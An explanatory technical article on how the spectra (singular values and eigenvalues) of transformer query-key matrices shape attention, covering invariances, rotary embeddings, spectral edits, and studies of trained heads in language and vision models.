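# Controlling attention in transformers by changing the spectra of query-key matrices

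## What is a query-key matrix, and which spectrum is being changed?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and moves information between them through components called attention heads. Each head has a query-key matrix, a grid of learned numbers used to compute how strongly each token attends to the others. The matrix's spectrum is its set of eigenvalues or singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along particular directions. Researchers have recently begun to change these values, both in trained models and during training, to test mathematical predictions about how attention will change.

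Papers use the word "spectrum" for several different sets of numbers, and some of these can change completely without changing what the attention head computes.

### How a head computes attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and later language models kept its attention formula. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*). For every token, the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back in.

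A head multiplies a token's vector x by three learned matrices. The products are a query (x W_Q), a key (x W_K) and a value (x W_V), each only 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The score that token x gives token y is the dot product of x's query with y's key. The head divides the score by the square root of the key length, here 8, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For all tokens at once, with queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V, the formula is:

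Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q K^T / √d_k) V

The final multiplication by V gives each token an average of the values of the tokens it attends to, weighted by its attention weights. In models such as GPT-2, a mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Another matrix maps the average back to 768 numbers, and each head in a layer independently adds its result to the residual stream.

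Suppose a token can attend to three tokens, whose scores after scaling are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of its attention. If every score doubles, the shares become 87, 12 and 2 per cent (rounded), so a stronger query-key matrix makes attention sharper. If every score rises by 5, the shares stay the same, because only the differences between scores matter. A high score therefore does not guarantee much attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) notes that its explanations of individual scores leave out this competition between positions.

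Attention entropy measures how evenly a token spreads its attention. It is minus the sum of a_j × ln(a_j), where a_j is the attention weight on token j. The shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent have an entropy of about 0.83, the sharper set has 0.44, and three equal shares would have the maximum of 1.10. A token that attends to only one other token has an entropy of zero. A head with low entropy can still concentrate on the wrong token. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, therefore use "selective attention" only for concentration on earlier tokens that matter to the current computation.

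### Only the product enters the score

Writing out the dot product shows that the query and key matrices never act separately on the score:

(x W_Q)(y W_K)^T = x W_Q W_K^T y^T = x W_QK y^T

The matrix in the middle, W_QK = W_Q W_K^T, is the query-key matrix. Many papers write it as W_Q^T W_K because they treat tokens as columns instead of rows. In GPT-2 small it is 768 by 768, with about 590,000 entries. A working model never builds this matrix because doing so would be horribly inefficient, as Elhage and colleagues point out, but the scores are the same either way.

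W_Q and W_K each have 768 rows and 64 columns, so a head represents each query and key with only 64 numbers. The rank of W_QK (the number of independent directions it responds to) is therefore at most 64, and at least 704 of its 768 singular values are zero. If two tokens differ only in directions that W_QK does not respond to, they get the same attention scores.

In the formula, x and y stand for normalised vectors, because the model normalises each vector before it enters the head. The formula also omits the learned constants that GPT-2 adds to its queries and keys. The constant in the keys shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount, so it cancels in the softmax, but the constant in the queries leaves a term that gives some tokens y higher scores whatever x is. Editing W_QK alone does not change that term. Elhage and colleagues handle such constants by folding them into the weights,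 with an extra input that always equals one.

### The different spectra

The singular values of W_QK have the most direct link to the scores. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into at most 64 non-zero pieces. Piece k consists of a query-side direction u_k, a key-side direction v_k and a strength σ_k, which is the singular value. The score is the sum over all the pieces:

x W_QK y^T = Σ σ_k (x · u_k)(y · v_k)

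A term contributes a lot when x points along u_k, y points along v_k and σ_k is large. Setting σ_k to zero deletes the term, and doubling σ_k doubles it. Because singular values are never negative, whether a term raises or lowers the score depends on how x and y lie relative to u_k and v_k.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. Eigenvalues can be negative, and those of a non-symmetric matrix can also be complex, which indicates rotation. Elhage and colleagues, discussing a different matrix of the attention head, expect a random matrix to have many complex eigenvalues. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, so anyone who edits one has to edit its partner as well to keep the weights real.

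To avoid complex eigenvalues, some researchers work with the symmetric part of the matrix, (W_QK + W_QK^T)/2. Its eigenvalues are real, and its eigenvectors can be chosen to be orthogonal. The rest of the matrix, (W_QK − W_QK^T)/2, is the skew-symmetric part. In *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) call the symmetric part mutual because it gives a pair of tokens the same score in both directions. They call the skew-symmetric part directional because its score changes sign when the tokens swap roles. Only the symmetric part contributes to a token's score with itself. A token's component along an eigenvector raises that score if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

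These spectra can be very different. Suppose a toy head represents each token with two numbers, and its query-key matrix W_QK has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). The score is then twice the first number of x times the second number of y. Both eigenvalues of W_QK are zero, but its singular values are 2 and 0, and its symmetric part has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Someone who looked only at the eigenvalues of W_QK could wrongly conclude that the head does nothing.

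Other papers use the singular values of W_Q or W_K separately, or use activations (the vectors a model computes while processing a text) instead of weights. Stacking the key vectors or residual-stream vectors (hidden states) of all tokens in a text gives a matrix whose singular values depend on both the text and the model.

### Trading W_Q against W_K

The separate spectra of W_Q and W_K have a serious weakness. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix G, replace W_Q by W_Q G and replace W_K by W_K G^-T, the transpose of the inverse. In the product the two changes cancel:

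(W_Q G)(W_K G^-T)^T = W_Q G G^-1 W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T

Doubling W_Q and halving W_K doubles every singular value of W_Q and halves every singular value of W_K, but leaves the scores and attention weights exactly the same. This is the simplest case of a lemma in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026).

If W_Q has full rank, some G makes all 64 of its singular values equal to one, and the singular values of W_K then become exactly those of W_QK. Another G gives W_Q one huge singular value and 63 tiny ones. The head attends identically in every case, so the spectrum of W_Q alone cannot explain what the head attends to. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) makes the general point that two products determine a head's behaviour, the query-key product and the value-output product.

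The split between the two matrices does matter once training resumes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that when W_Q grows by some factor and W_K shrinks by the same factor, W_Q's gradient (the signal used to adjust its weights) shrinks by that factor and W_K's grows by it. Two heads with identical attention can therefore learn differently.

For GPT-2 small, the possibilities look like this:

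| Spectrum | Possible values | Non-zero values, at most | Unchanged by a trade between W_Q and W_K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of W_QK | positive, negative or complex | 64 | yes |
| Eigenvalues of the symmetric part of W_QK | positive or negative | 128 | yes |
| Singular values of W_QK | positive | 64 | yes |
| Singular values of W_Q or W_K alone | positive | 64 each | no |
| Singular values of a text's key vectors | positive | 64 | no |
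| Singular values of a text's residual-stream vectors | positive | 768 | yes |

The symmetric part can have twice as many non-zero values as W_QK because it combines the directions that W_Q reads with those that W_K reads.

### Measuring and computing a spectrum

The participation ratio measures how concentrated a spectrum is by dividing the square of the sum of its values by the sum of their squares. It is 4 for four equal values but 144/84, or about 1.7, for the values 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the second spectrum behaves roughly as if fewer than two directions carried it.

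Shihab and colleagues compute the participation ratio from squared singular values, reasoning that the square measures a direction's energy. A head with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 then has a ratio of 1.7, whereas the unsquared values would give 3. The ratio of W_Q alone means little for attention, since a suitable G can move it anywhere from just above 1 to 64.

None of this requires a decomposition of the full 768 × 768 matrix. Tiwari and colleagues first split each factor with a standard procedure, the QR decomposition. It gives W_Q = A S and W_K = B T, where A and B have 64 perpendicular columns of length one and S and T are 64 × 64 matrices. Then:

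W_QK = A (S T^T) B^T

A and B map into the larger space without stretching anything, so the small matrix S T^T has the same non-zero singular values as W_QK. Multiplying the small matrix's singular directions by A and B gives the corresponding directions in the residual stream. The computation needed for a decomposition grows roughly with the cube of the width, so reducing the width from 768 to 64 cuts it by a factor of more than a thousand.

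The eigenvalues are even easier to compute. A product AB has the same non-zero eigenvalues as BA, so Elhage and colleagues recommend computing them from the 64 × 64 matrix W_K^T W_Q. That matrix does not in general have the same singular values as the full query-key matrix, so this shortcut cannot replace the one for singular values.

### Rotary embeddings and shared keys

GPT-2 adds information about position to each token's vector at the input, and W_QK then handles it like anything else in the residual stream. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings instead. They group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. In the dot product only the difference between the two positions survives. For tokens a distance δ apart, the score becomes:

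x W_Q R(δ) W_K^T y^T

The rotation R(δ) sits between W_Q and W_K^T, so the head's effective product has different singular values and directions at each distance. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) splits the score into a static term, which uses the plain W_Q W_K^T, and a positional term for whatever the rotation adds. The plain product is guaranteed to give the full score only at distance zero, when a token attends to itself.

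Rotation also restricts how G can change W_Q and W_K, because G must now preserve the scores at every distance. Bento shows that G can then apply only one rotation and one rescaling to each pair of coordinates. For a head of width 64, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers out of 4,096, which is still enough to change the separate spectra of W_Q and W_K.

Anyone who wants to remove the strongest direction therefore has to choose which product to remove it from. Shihab and colleagues compare several methods. One averages the product over many pairs of positions, removes the strongest directions of the average, and uses the resulting fixed matrix in the head, which then loses its normal sensitivity to distance. Another edits W_Q and W_K separately and leaves the rest of the model's computation intact, but the strongest directions of the factors are not those of the product, and changing both factors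 at once adds a term in which the two changes multiply each other. As a compromise, Shihab and colleagues search for small changes to W_Q and W_K that together best approximate the desired change in the product across a sample of position pairs.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix to save memory, so changing W_K for one head also alters the others in its group. Tiwari and colleagues therefore leave W_K unchanged. They edit the singular values of a head's query-key product, then compute the smallest change to W_Q that reproduces the edited product with the original W_K. Apart from a small correction for numerical stability, this method is exact for the product itself, because changing a singular value keeps the key-side directions within the space that W_K already covers. The directions of the symmetric part usually mix the space covered by W_Q with the space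 covered by W_K, so changing W_Q alone can usually only approximate an edit to that part.

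## How do eigenvalues decide which tokens attend to which?

Each eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W_QK adds a term to every attention score. A positive eigenvalue raises the score between two tokens that lie on the same side along its eigenvector, and a negative eigenvalue lowers it. Every token lies on the same side as itself, so negative eigenvalues can make a head attend to related tokens while avoiding copies of the current one. But nearly every possible head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so their presence alone doesn't show that a head behaves this way.

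### The score as a sum over eigenvectors

Let S be the symmetric part of W_QK and T the skew-symmetric part. The score that token x gives token y is then:

x W_QK y^T = x S y^T + x T y^T

The first term is the average of the scores that x and y give each other, and the second is half the difference between them. If x gives y a score of 4 and y gives x a score of 2, S contributes 3 to both scores, while T contributes 1 to x's score for y and −1 to y's score for x.

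T drops out when a token scores itself. The term x T x^T is a single number, so transposing it changes nothing, but transposing also turns T into −T:

x T x^T = (x T x^T)^T = x T^T x^T = −x T x^T

Only zero equals its own negative.

S has perpendicular eigenvectors p_i of length one, with eigenvalues λ_i. The dot product p_i · x is the token's coordinate along p_i. In these coordinates the contribution of S becomes a plain sum:

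x S y^T = Σ λ_i (p_i · x)(p_i · y)

x S x^T = Σ λ_i (p_i · x)²

The second line gives a token's full score with itself, except for the learned constants in models such as GPT-2. Squares are never negative, so a negative eigenvalue can only lower this score. In the first line, a negative eigenvalue raises the score when the two coordinates have opposite signs.

### A worked example

Suppose a head reads two directions. One represents a token's category, with eigenvalue 2, and the other distinguishes tokens within a category, with eigenvalue −1. Let the token "red" have coordinates (1, 1), "blue" (1, −1) and "cat" (0, 0), and let T be zero for now. Red's scores are:

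- for blue: 2 × 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 3
- for itself: 2 × 1² + (−1) × 1² = 1
- for cat: 0

Red and blue share a category, which adds 2 to each of the first two scores. The identity direction adds 1 for blue and subtracts 1 for red. A second copy of red elsewhere in the text would also score 1 if position plays no role.

To test the effect of the negative eigenvalue, multiply it by a factor α. Red now scores itself 2 − α and blue 2 + α, and its score for cat remains 0. If red can attend to one copy of each token, and the scores need no further scaling, the softmax gives these weights (rounded):

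| α | Score for blue | Score for red | Score for cat | Weight on blue | Weight on red | Weight on cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 25% | 69% | 6% |

Removing the negative eigenvalue makes "red" attend equally to "blue" and itself. The weight on "cat" also rises from 4 to 6 per cent, although its score doesn't change, because the other scores become less extreme. Reversing the eigenvalue's sign instead moves most of the attention to "red".

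Blue's score minus red's is 2α, so the preference switches at α = 0. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) proves for W_QK in general that the softmax preserves the order of a token's scores, so it cannot move that point.

Adding a skew-symmetric part T with rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0) makes red's score for blue 4 and blue's score for red 2, and leaves red's score for itself at 1. Under GPT-2's mask, only the later of two tokens can attend to the earlier one, so the head uses the 4 if blue comes first in the text and the 2 if red does. When blue comes first, red's weight on itself falls from 11 to 5 per cent, because blue's higher score gives it a larger share of red's attention. T therefore doesn't affect a token's score with itself, but it can change the token's attention weight on itself.

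Does a head need a negative eigenvalue to prefer blue over red? For any two tokens, add their scores with themselves and subtract the scores they give each other. T cancels, which leaves:

Σ λ_i (p_i · (x − y))²

If no eigenvalue is negative, this sum cannot be negative, so the two tokens cannot both score each other higher than themselves. Red and blue do, and their sum is −4. If only one token scores the other higher than itself, there may be no negative eigenvalue. For example, with a single eigenvalue of 1 and tokens at coordinates 1 and 2, the first token scores itself 1 and the second 2, because the second has a longer vector.

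### Why half the eigenvalues are negative

Having negative eigenvalues does not distinguish heads that avoid same-token attention from other heads. Prompted by a case study of a self-avoiding head in GPT-2, O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, computed the eigenvalues of S for all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models. In every head, exactly half of the non-zero eigenvalues were negative. Each head in GPT-2 small, for example, has 64 positive, 64 negative and 640 zero eigenvalues.

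O'Desky proves that this balance follows from how attention heads are constructed. Let N be the length of a token's vector and n the head dimension (the length of each query and key). If the 2n columns of W_Q and W_K together are linearly independent, S has n positive and n negative eigenvalues, and the remaining N − 2n are zero.

The condition requires n to be at most half of N, which is true in all fourteen models. When n is in this range, nearly all weights satisfy the condition. The exceptions require an exact coincidence among the weights, which has zero probability when the weights are drawn at random.

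The reason is visible once S is written as a difference:

S = ¼ (W_Q + W_K)(W_Q + W_K)^T − ¼ (W_Q − W_K)(W_Q − W_K)^T

A token with query q and key k therefore has a score with itself of ¼|q + k|² − ¼|q − k|². This adds a square for each of the n coordinates of q + k and subtracts one for each of the n coordinates of q − k. Because the columns are independent, every choice of q and k comes from some token vector, so all 2n squares can vary separately. By Sylvester's law of inertia, there are then n positive and n negative eigenvalues, though their sizes need not be equal.

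O'Desky's own proof takes a different approach, which also limits the number of positive and negative eigenvalues. Token vectors with a query of zero form a space of at least N − n dimensions, and each has a score of zero with itself. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a space where every non-zero vector has a positive score with itself. The two spaces share only the zero vector, so there are at most n positive eigenvalues. By the same argument, there are at most n negative ones. These limits hold for any weights, and independence is needed only to show that the head reaches them.

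The red and blue example fits the smallest case, N = 2 and n = 1. Let W_Q be the column (√2, 1) and W_K the column (√2, −1). The symmetric part of their product has eigenvalues 2 and −1, as before. Red's query is 2.41 and its key is 0.41, so its score with itself is 1. Blue's key is 2.41, so red's score for blue is 5.83, while blue's score for red is only 0.17. These two scores still average 3, but a head this narrow cannot have this S without a large T.

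Rotary position embeddings preserve the balance. They replace W_Q with W_Q R(δ), whose columns span the same space, so the count stays the same at every distance, although the sizes of the eigenvalues can change. O'Desky also extends the result to ALiBi, which subtracts a distance penalty from the score and leaves W_QK unchanged.

Some heads are exceptions to the theorem. If W_Q and W_K are identical, the subtracted half of the formula vanishes and no eigenvalue is negative. Very wide heads can also be exceptions. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) describes query and key matrices built so that the eigenvalues of S are all positive, all negative, or half positive and half negative. By O'Desky's limit, a head can have N eigenvalues of one sign only if it is as wide as the token vector, and the heads in the survey are at most an eighth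 as wide.

Any ordinary head can thus have negative eigenvalues, and their effect depends on how large they are and how strongly real tokens project onto their directions. Suppose red and blue had coordinates (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) in the first version of the example. With the same eigenvalues of 2 and −1, red would score blue 2.01 and itself 1.99, so the head would barely avoid same-token attention.

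### What varies from head to head

If token vectors pointed in random directions, a token's average score with itself would be proportional to the sum of the head's eigenvalues, and its average score with an unrelated token would be zero. A head whose eigenvalues have a positive sum would therefore favour copies of the current token. Real token vectors are not random, so this is only a baseline.

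O'Desky sorts the positive eigenvalues and the absolute values of the negative ones into two lists and compares them rank by rank. If the mismatch accounts for at most 2 per cent of the total squared size of S, the head counts as mirrored. Otherwise it leans towards the side with the larger surplus.

| Model | Heads | Positive side larger | Mirrored | Negative side larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
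| GPT-2 large | 720 | 64.3% | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| OPT-13B | 1,600 | 75.7% | 6.0% | 18.3% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 960 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,280 | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
| All fourteen models | 9,512 | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

The bottom row needs some care because six OPT models supply just over half of the heads, and at least 71 per cent of the heads in each of them lean to the positive side. The BLOOM models and Mistral look quite different. Random query and key matrices give almost perfectly mirrored spectra, so a clear surplus on either side comes from training.

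Training also makes W_QK more symmetric. The squared sizes of S and T add up to that of W_QK, and for random weights each accounts for about half. In each of the fourteen models, S has a larger share than it would for random weights in between 76 and 99 per cent of heads. Saponati and colleagues had already measured many models and found more symmetry in encoders, which process text in both directions, than in decoders such as GPT-2, which use only the preceding text. They explain the encoder result by arguing that each pair of tokens contributes two weight updates, with the tokens' roles swapped, and that these updates are roughly transposes of each other. That argument does not cover decoders, and O'Desky does not explain the bias towards symmetry in them.

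The two sorted lists are also nearly proportional. Multiplying the positive list by a single number reproduces the negative list with a median relative error of 0.13, and for 80 per cent of heads the error is between 0.05 and 0.33. A histogram of the non-zero eigenvalues typically has one hump on each side of zero. O'Desky models each hump with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, though two other common distributions fit about equally well. For 5.8 per cent of heads, at least one of the fitted humps peaks at zero.

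O'Desky then divides the squared size of W_QK into four shares: the part in T, the part of S in which positive and negative eigenvalues match, the surplus on the positive side, and the surplus on the negative side. For the narrow red and blue head, the shares are 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 and 0. In any rank-one matrix, the first two shares are equal and at most one side has a surplus.

Trained heads cluster near this pattern in thirteen of the fourteen models, all except OPT-350M, but they are far from rank one. Their median participation ratio, computed from squared singular values, is 48.5, and fewer than 1 per cent have a ratio below 2. The proportional lists explain part of the resemblance, because they prevent large surpluses on both sides at once, but they do not explain why T should be as large as the matched part of S.

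S and T also have closely related spectra. In the narrow head, both singular values of T are √2, the geometric mean of 2 and 1. In trained heads, the most common singular value of T, as estimated from the fitted curve, is also close to the geometric mean of the two peaks of S, with median ratios of 1.01 to 1.05 across models. The sorted eigenvalue sizes of S and singular values of T have median correlations of 0.986 to 0.997. These correlations are weaker evidence of a relationship than they seem, since any two lists sorted in decreasing order tend to correlate strongly.

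These statistics are computed from weights alone, so they contain no information about where actual tokens lie. They cover only decoders, with the rotary models measured at distance zero. O'Desky therefore proposes them as ways to describe and classify heads, and cautions that they do not identify what a head computes. Other theoretical work links how narrowly attention concentrates to the variance of the eigenvalues, which again depends on their sizes.

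### Eigenvalues depend on coordinates

Another weakness of the eigenvalues' sizes is that they depend on the units used to measure each direction, although the signs do not. If we measure the identity direction of the first example in units half as large, red becomes (1, 2) and blue becomes (1, −2). To keep the scores the same, the eigenvalue of that direction must change from −1 to −0.25. In units ten times the original size, red would be (1, 0.1) and the eigenvalue would be −100. The head behaves identically in all three cases, but the identity direction looks minor in the second and overwhelming in the third.

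If we replace every token vector x with x C, where C is an invertible matrix, the scores stay the same as long as we also replace W_QK with C^-1 W_QK C^-T. S changes in the same way. The eigenvalues of S stay the same for every head only if C is a rotation or reflection, but by Sylvester's law, the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues never change. By contrast, the trade between W_Q and W_K leaves W_QK and all its eigenvalues unchanged.

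The issue arises in GPT-2 because the normalisation step before each head multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. A researcher can treat the gains as part of the token vectors or absorb them into W_Q and W_K. The choice does not affect attention, but it generally changes the eigenvalues, singular values and participation ratios. O'Desky's formulation leaves out layer normalisation, so another convention could change the sizes reported above, though it would not change the balance of signs.

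The same problem affects edits. The result of halving all negative eigenvalues depends on which directions count as perpendicular, and unequal gains change that, so the same edit can produce two heads with different attention. Comparing contributions to real scores is safer than comparing eigenvalues alone. In all three versions of the example above, the identity direction's contribution λ_i (p_i · x)² is −1 for red.

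### Eigenvalue edits and singular-value edits

When T is zero, the singular values of W_QK are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The first version of the example has singular values 2 and 1. Setting the smaller one to zero is the same edit as setting α = 0. Setting the larger one to zero removes the category direction, and red's scores become 1 for blue, −1 for itself and 0 for cat. Ranking the directions by singular value does not show that one favours same-token attention and the other opposes it.

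Once T is present, editing singular values has a different effect from editing the eigenvalues of S. The narrow head has a single singular value, 3. Halving it halves all of red's scores, from 5.83 to 2.91 for blue and from 1 to 0.5 for red itself, so attention becomes more even but blue still scores higher. Changing the negative eigenvalue of S alters the balance between the two scores and leaves T's contribution unchanged.

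Tiwari and colleagues make the same distinction for vision-language models. The singular directions of W_QK generally mix S and T, so damping the strongest ones changes both parts of the head. To find out which part causes an effect, they also edit the eigenvalues of S and the singular values of T separately. The singular values of T come in equal pairs, so they have to change both values in a pair equally to keep T skew-symmetric.

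Eigenvalue edits are harder to put back into a model's weights. Reversing the sign of every negative eigenvalue of S in a GPT-2 small head would give S 128 positive eigenvalues, but O'Desky's limit for a head of that width is 64. No choice of W_Q and W_K can therefore produce the edited matrix. A researcher can still compute attention from the full matrix, but the result is no longer an ordinary GPT-2 head. Reducing or removing singular values avoids this problem because it cannot increase the rank of W_QK.

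The alternative is to approximate the edit by changing W_Q alone, but this can be very inaccurate. In the narrow head at α = 0, Tiwari and colleagues' formula, without its small stabilising term, lowers red's query from 2.41 to 2.08. The intended edit raises red's score with itself from 1 to 2, but the approximation lowers it to 0.86 because a head of width one can only scale all of red's scores together. Wider heads have more freedom, but the toy case shows why experimenters should measure an edited model's actual scores before attributing any change in behaviour to the intended spectrum.

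## Do the spectra of trained heads reveal what the heads do?

The spectra of trained heads only partly reveal what the heads do. In several kinds of model, heads whose query-key eigenvalues have a positive sum tend to match tokens that have something in common, and heads with a negative sum tend to pick out contrasts. But the sum is a coarse average and can be positive even in a head that avoids same-token attention. Singular values alone are even less informative, because reversing the sign of every score leaves them unchanged. Most of this evidence also comes from inspecting trained models without changing their spectra.

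### The eigenvalue sum in induction heads

An induction head continues text that has occurred before. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and the current token is "Aunt", the head attends to "Sally" because the token before it was "Aunt". This relies on a head in an earlier layer that writes information about each token into the residual stream of the next token, where the induction head's keys read it.

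Let E be a matrix whose rows are the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and let M be the matrix that the earlier head applies to a token before writing the result to the next position. The relevant part of the induction head's score is then an entry of this matrix:

E W_QK M^T E^T

The entry in row a and column b is the score that the current token a gives to a position preceded by b. The diagonal entries, where a and b are the same token, are the scores for the matches that induction needs. Their sum is the matrix's trace, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used this trace as a sign of same-token matching.

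The matrix includes the earlier head's M, so the eigenvalues of W_QK alone might not show the match at all. The trace also leaves out the off-diagonal entries. If every entry of the matrix were 1, the trace would equal the vocabulary size, but this term would give every position the same score. Comparing the average diagonal entry with the average off-diagonal entry would be a better test for matching.

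### Two heads that find the missing name

Researchers can inspect every eigenvalue in a much smaller model. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on a task previously studied in GPT-2 small, which is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari reduced this to sequences of three names, such as John, Mary, John, between a start marker and an end marker. The model has to name the person who appears only once. There are six names and 60 possible sequences, and the models consist only of embeddings and attention heads.

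With one layer and one head, the model gives each of the two names a probability of about one half, but with two heads it is always right. The first head attends to the first two names and adds both to the output. The second adds roughly the right name minus the wrong one, which largely cancels the wrong name.

Adhikari computed the eigenvalues of E W_QK E^T, an 8 by 8 matrix of scores between the six names and two markers, and summarised them with this ratio:

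Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

Adhikari calls this ratio the fraction of positive eigenvalues, although it runs from −1 to 1. The first head has a real eigenvalue of about −5.2 and a complex pair of about 2.3 ± 1.6i. The eigenvalues add up to −0.6 and their absolute values to 10.8, so the ratio is −0.06. The second head has an eigenvalue of about −17.5 and a ratio of −0.65. In Adhikari's interpretation, negative eigenvalues suppress attention, while complex ones with a positive real part amplify it and add a rotation. The first head would then be roughly neutral and the second strongly inhibitory.

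This fits the heads' roles, but the eigenvalues are weak evidence for it. The model answers at the end marker, and with a single layer, only the end marker's query can affect that answer, so only one row of the matrix affects the answer. The eigenvalues also depend on the other seven rows, which include the scores between names.

The matrix also lacks information about position. When Adhikari gave all six names the same averaged vector, the first head's attention pattern looked the same as before, so this head selects by position. A model trained without position information reached only about 70 per cent accuracy.

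Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. What the first head gathers at the third name depends on the order of the names, and the second head uses the result mainly through its queries and keys. For such a model, a matrix that includes the earlier head's output, like the one for induction heads, would be more informative than E W_QK E^T.

### Similar and dissimilar image patches

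In vision transformers the tokens are patches of an image, and researchers have long debated whether patches attend mostly to others like themselves. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, took the singular value decomposition of W_QK for every head in 16 models from six families. For each singular direction they measured the cosine between the query side u_k and the key side v_k. It is 1 if the two sides are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. They then averaged the cosines, weighted by singular value:

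Σ σ_k (u_k · v_k) / Σ σ_k

The numerator is the trace of W_QK, so this measure is also a sum of eigenvalues, but divided by the sum of the singular values. For the same matrix, it is never further from zero than Adhikari's ratio.

In most of the models this average is high in early layers and falls with depth, and in some it reaches zero in the middle layers. Pan and colleagues conclude that early layers group similar patches, while later layers collect context from dissimilar ones. The average rises again in the last few layers of some models, including the DINO models, which learn without labels, and the DeiT models, which learn from a teacher network.

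They also measured attention directly, on 2,001 images that each show a group of similar objects and one odd object. In each image, they picked one patch on the odd object and one on the similar objects, and recorded how much attention each patch gave to its own kind of object, the other kind and the background. In most models, attention to the same kind dominated in the early layers, and attention to the background and the other kind grew with depth.

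SimMIM, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, instead gave more attention to the same kind of object in later layers. That trend disappeared after further training on image classification. This is the study's most useful comparison because only the training goal changes, not the architecture, and because the cosine average in SimMIM's last few layers changes in the same way as attention.

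A positive average doesn't mean that a head attends to copies of the current token. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 2 and −1, the average is 1/3, but "red" scores "blue" higher than itself. The head favors tokens in the same category but avoids identical ones, and the average can't show both. The calculation also leaves out the learned constant in the queries, which could draw attention to the background without affecting the spectrum of W_QK.

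Patches can also match because they are near each other rather than because they look alike. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes a way to separate these two reasons. It splits each patch's vector into a part for position and a part for content, then applies a singular value decomposition to these parts' query-key interaction.

### Symmetry and the training objective

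The skew-symmetric part T always has a trace of zero, so none of the measures above can detect it. Saponati and colleagues measured how much of W_QK lies in T with a symmetry score. Writing |A|² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A, the score is:

(|S|² − |T|²) / |W_QK|²

This score equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of W_QK divided by the sum of its squared singular values. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for a skew-symmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. The paper's definition has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts the range of −1 to 1 that the paper states. If the reported scores follow the stated range, BERT-base's score of 0.51 means the symmetric part S accounts for about 75 per cent of the squared size of W_QK, and GPT-2's score of 0.15 means about 58 per cent.

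They also define a directionality score: the total length of all unusually long rows minus that of all unusually long columns, divided by the sum of the two totals. A negative score means that long columns dominate, so a few coordinates of the attended token have an outsized effect. The score is unrelated to Tiwari and colleagues' use of "directional" for T.

This second score does not depend on the spectrum. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) has one long column. Rotating the token coordinates by 45 degrees turns it into a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), which has one long row. Both matrices have eigenvalues 1 and 0 and singular values √2 and 0, and the head behaves the same way with either one.

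Bidirectional training should favour symmetry because of the paired, roughly transposed updates described earlier. But both updates in a pair occur only if both tokens are hidden, and BERT-style training hides and predicts only about 15 per cent of the tokens. Only about 15 per cent of the updates between different tokens therefore have a partner. The pairing is a reason to expect some symmetry, but it doesn't explain the amount.

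The argument for next-token training is more delicate. Under the proof's assumptions about token vectors, serving as context tends to lengthen columns and being predicted tends to lengthen rows. The proof also assumes that most tokens serve as context more often than they are predicted, which makes the effect on columns larger. Over the whole vocabulary the two counts are equal, since every pair has one context token and one predicted token. So if most tokens serve as context more often, some others must be predicted more often. Whether real text has this pattern is an empirical question.

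Medians across the layers of some of the models look like this:

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | decoder | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | decoder | 0.03 | −0.17 |
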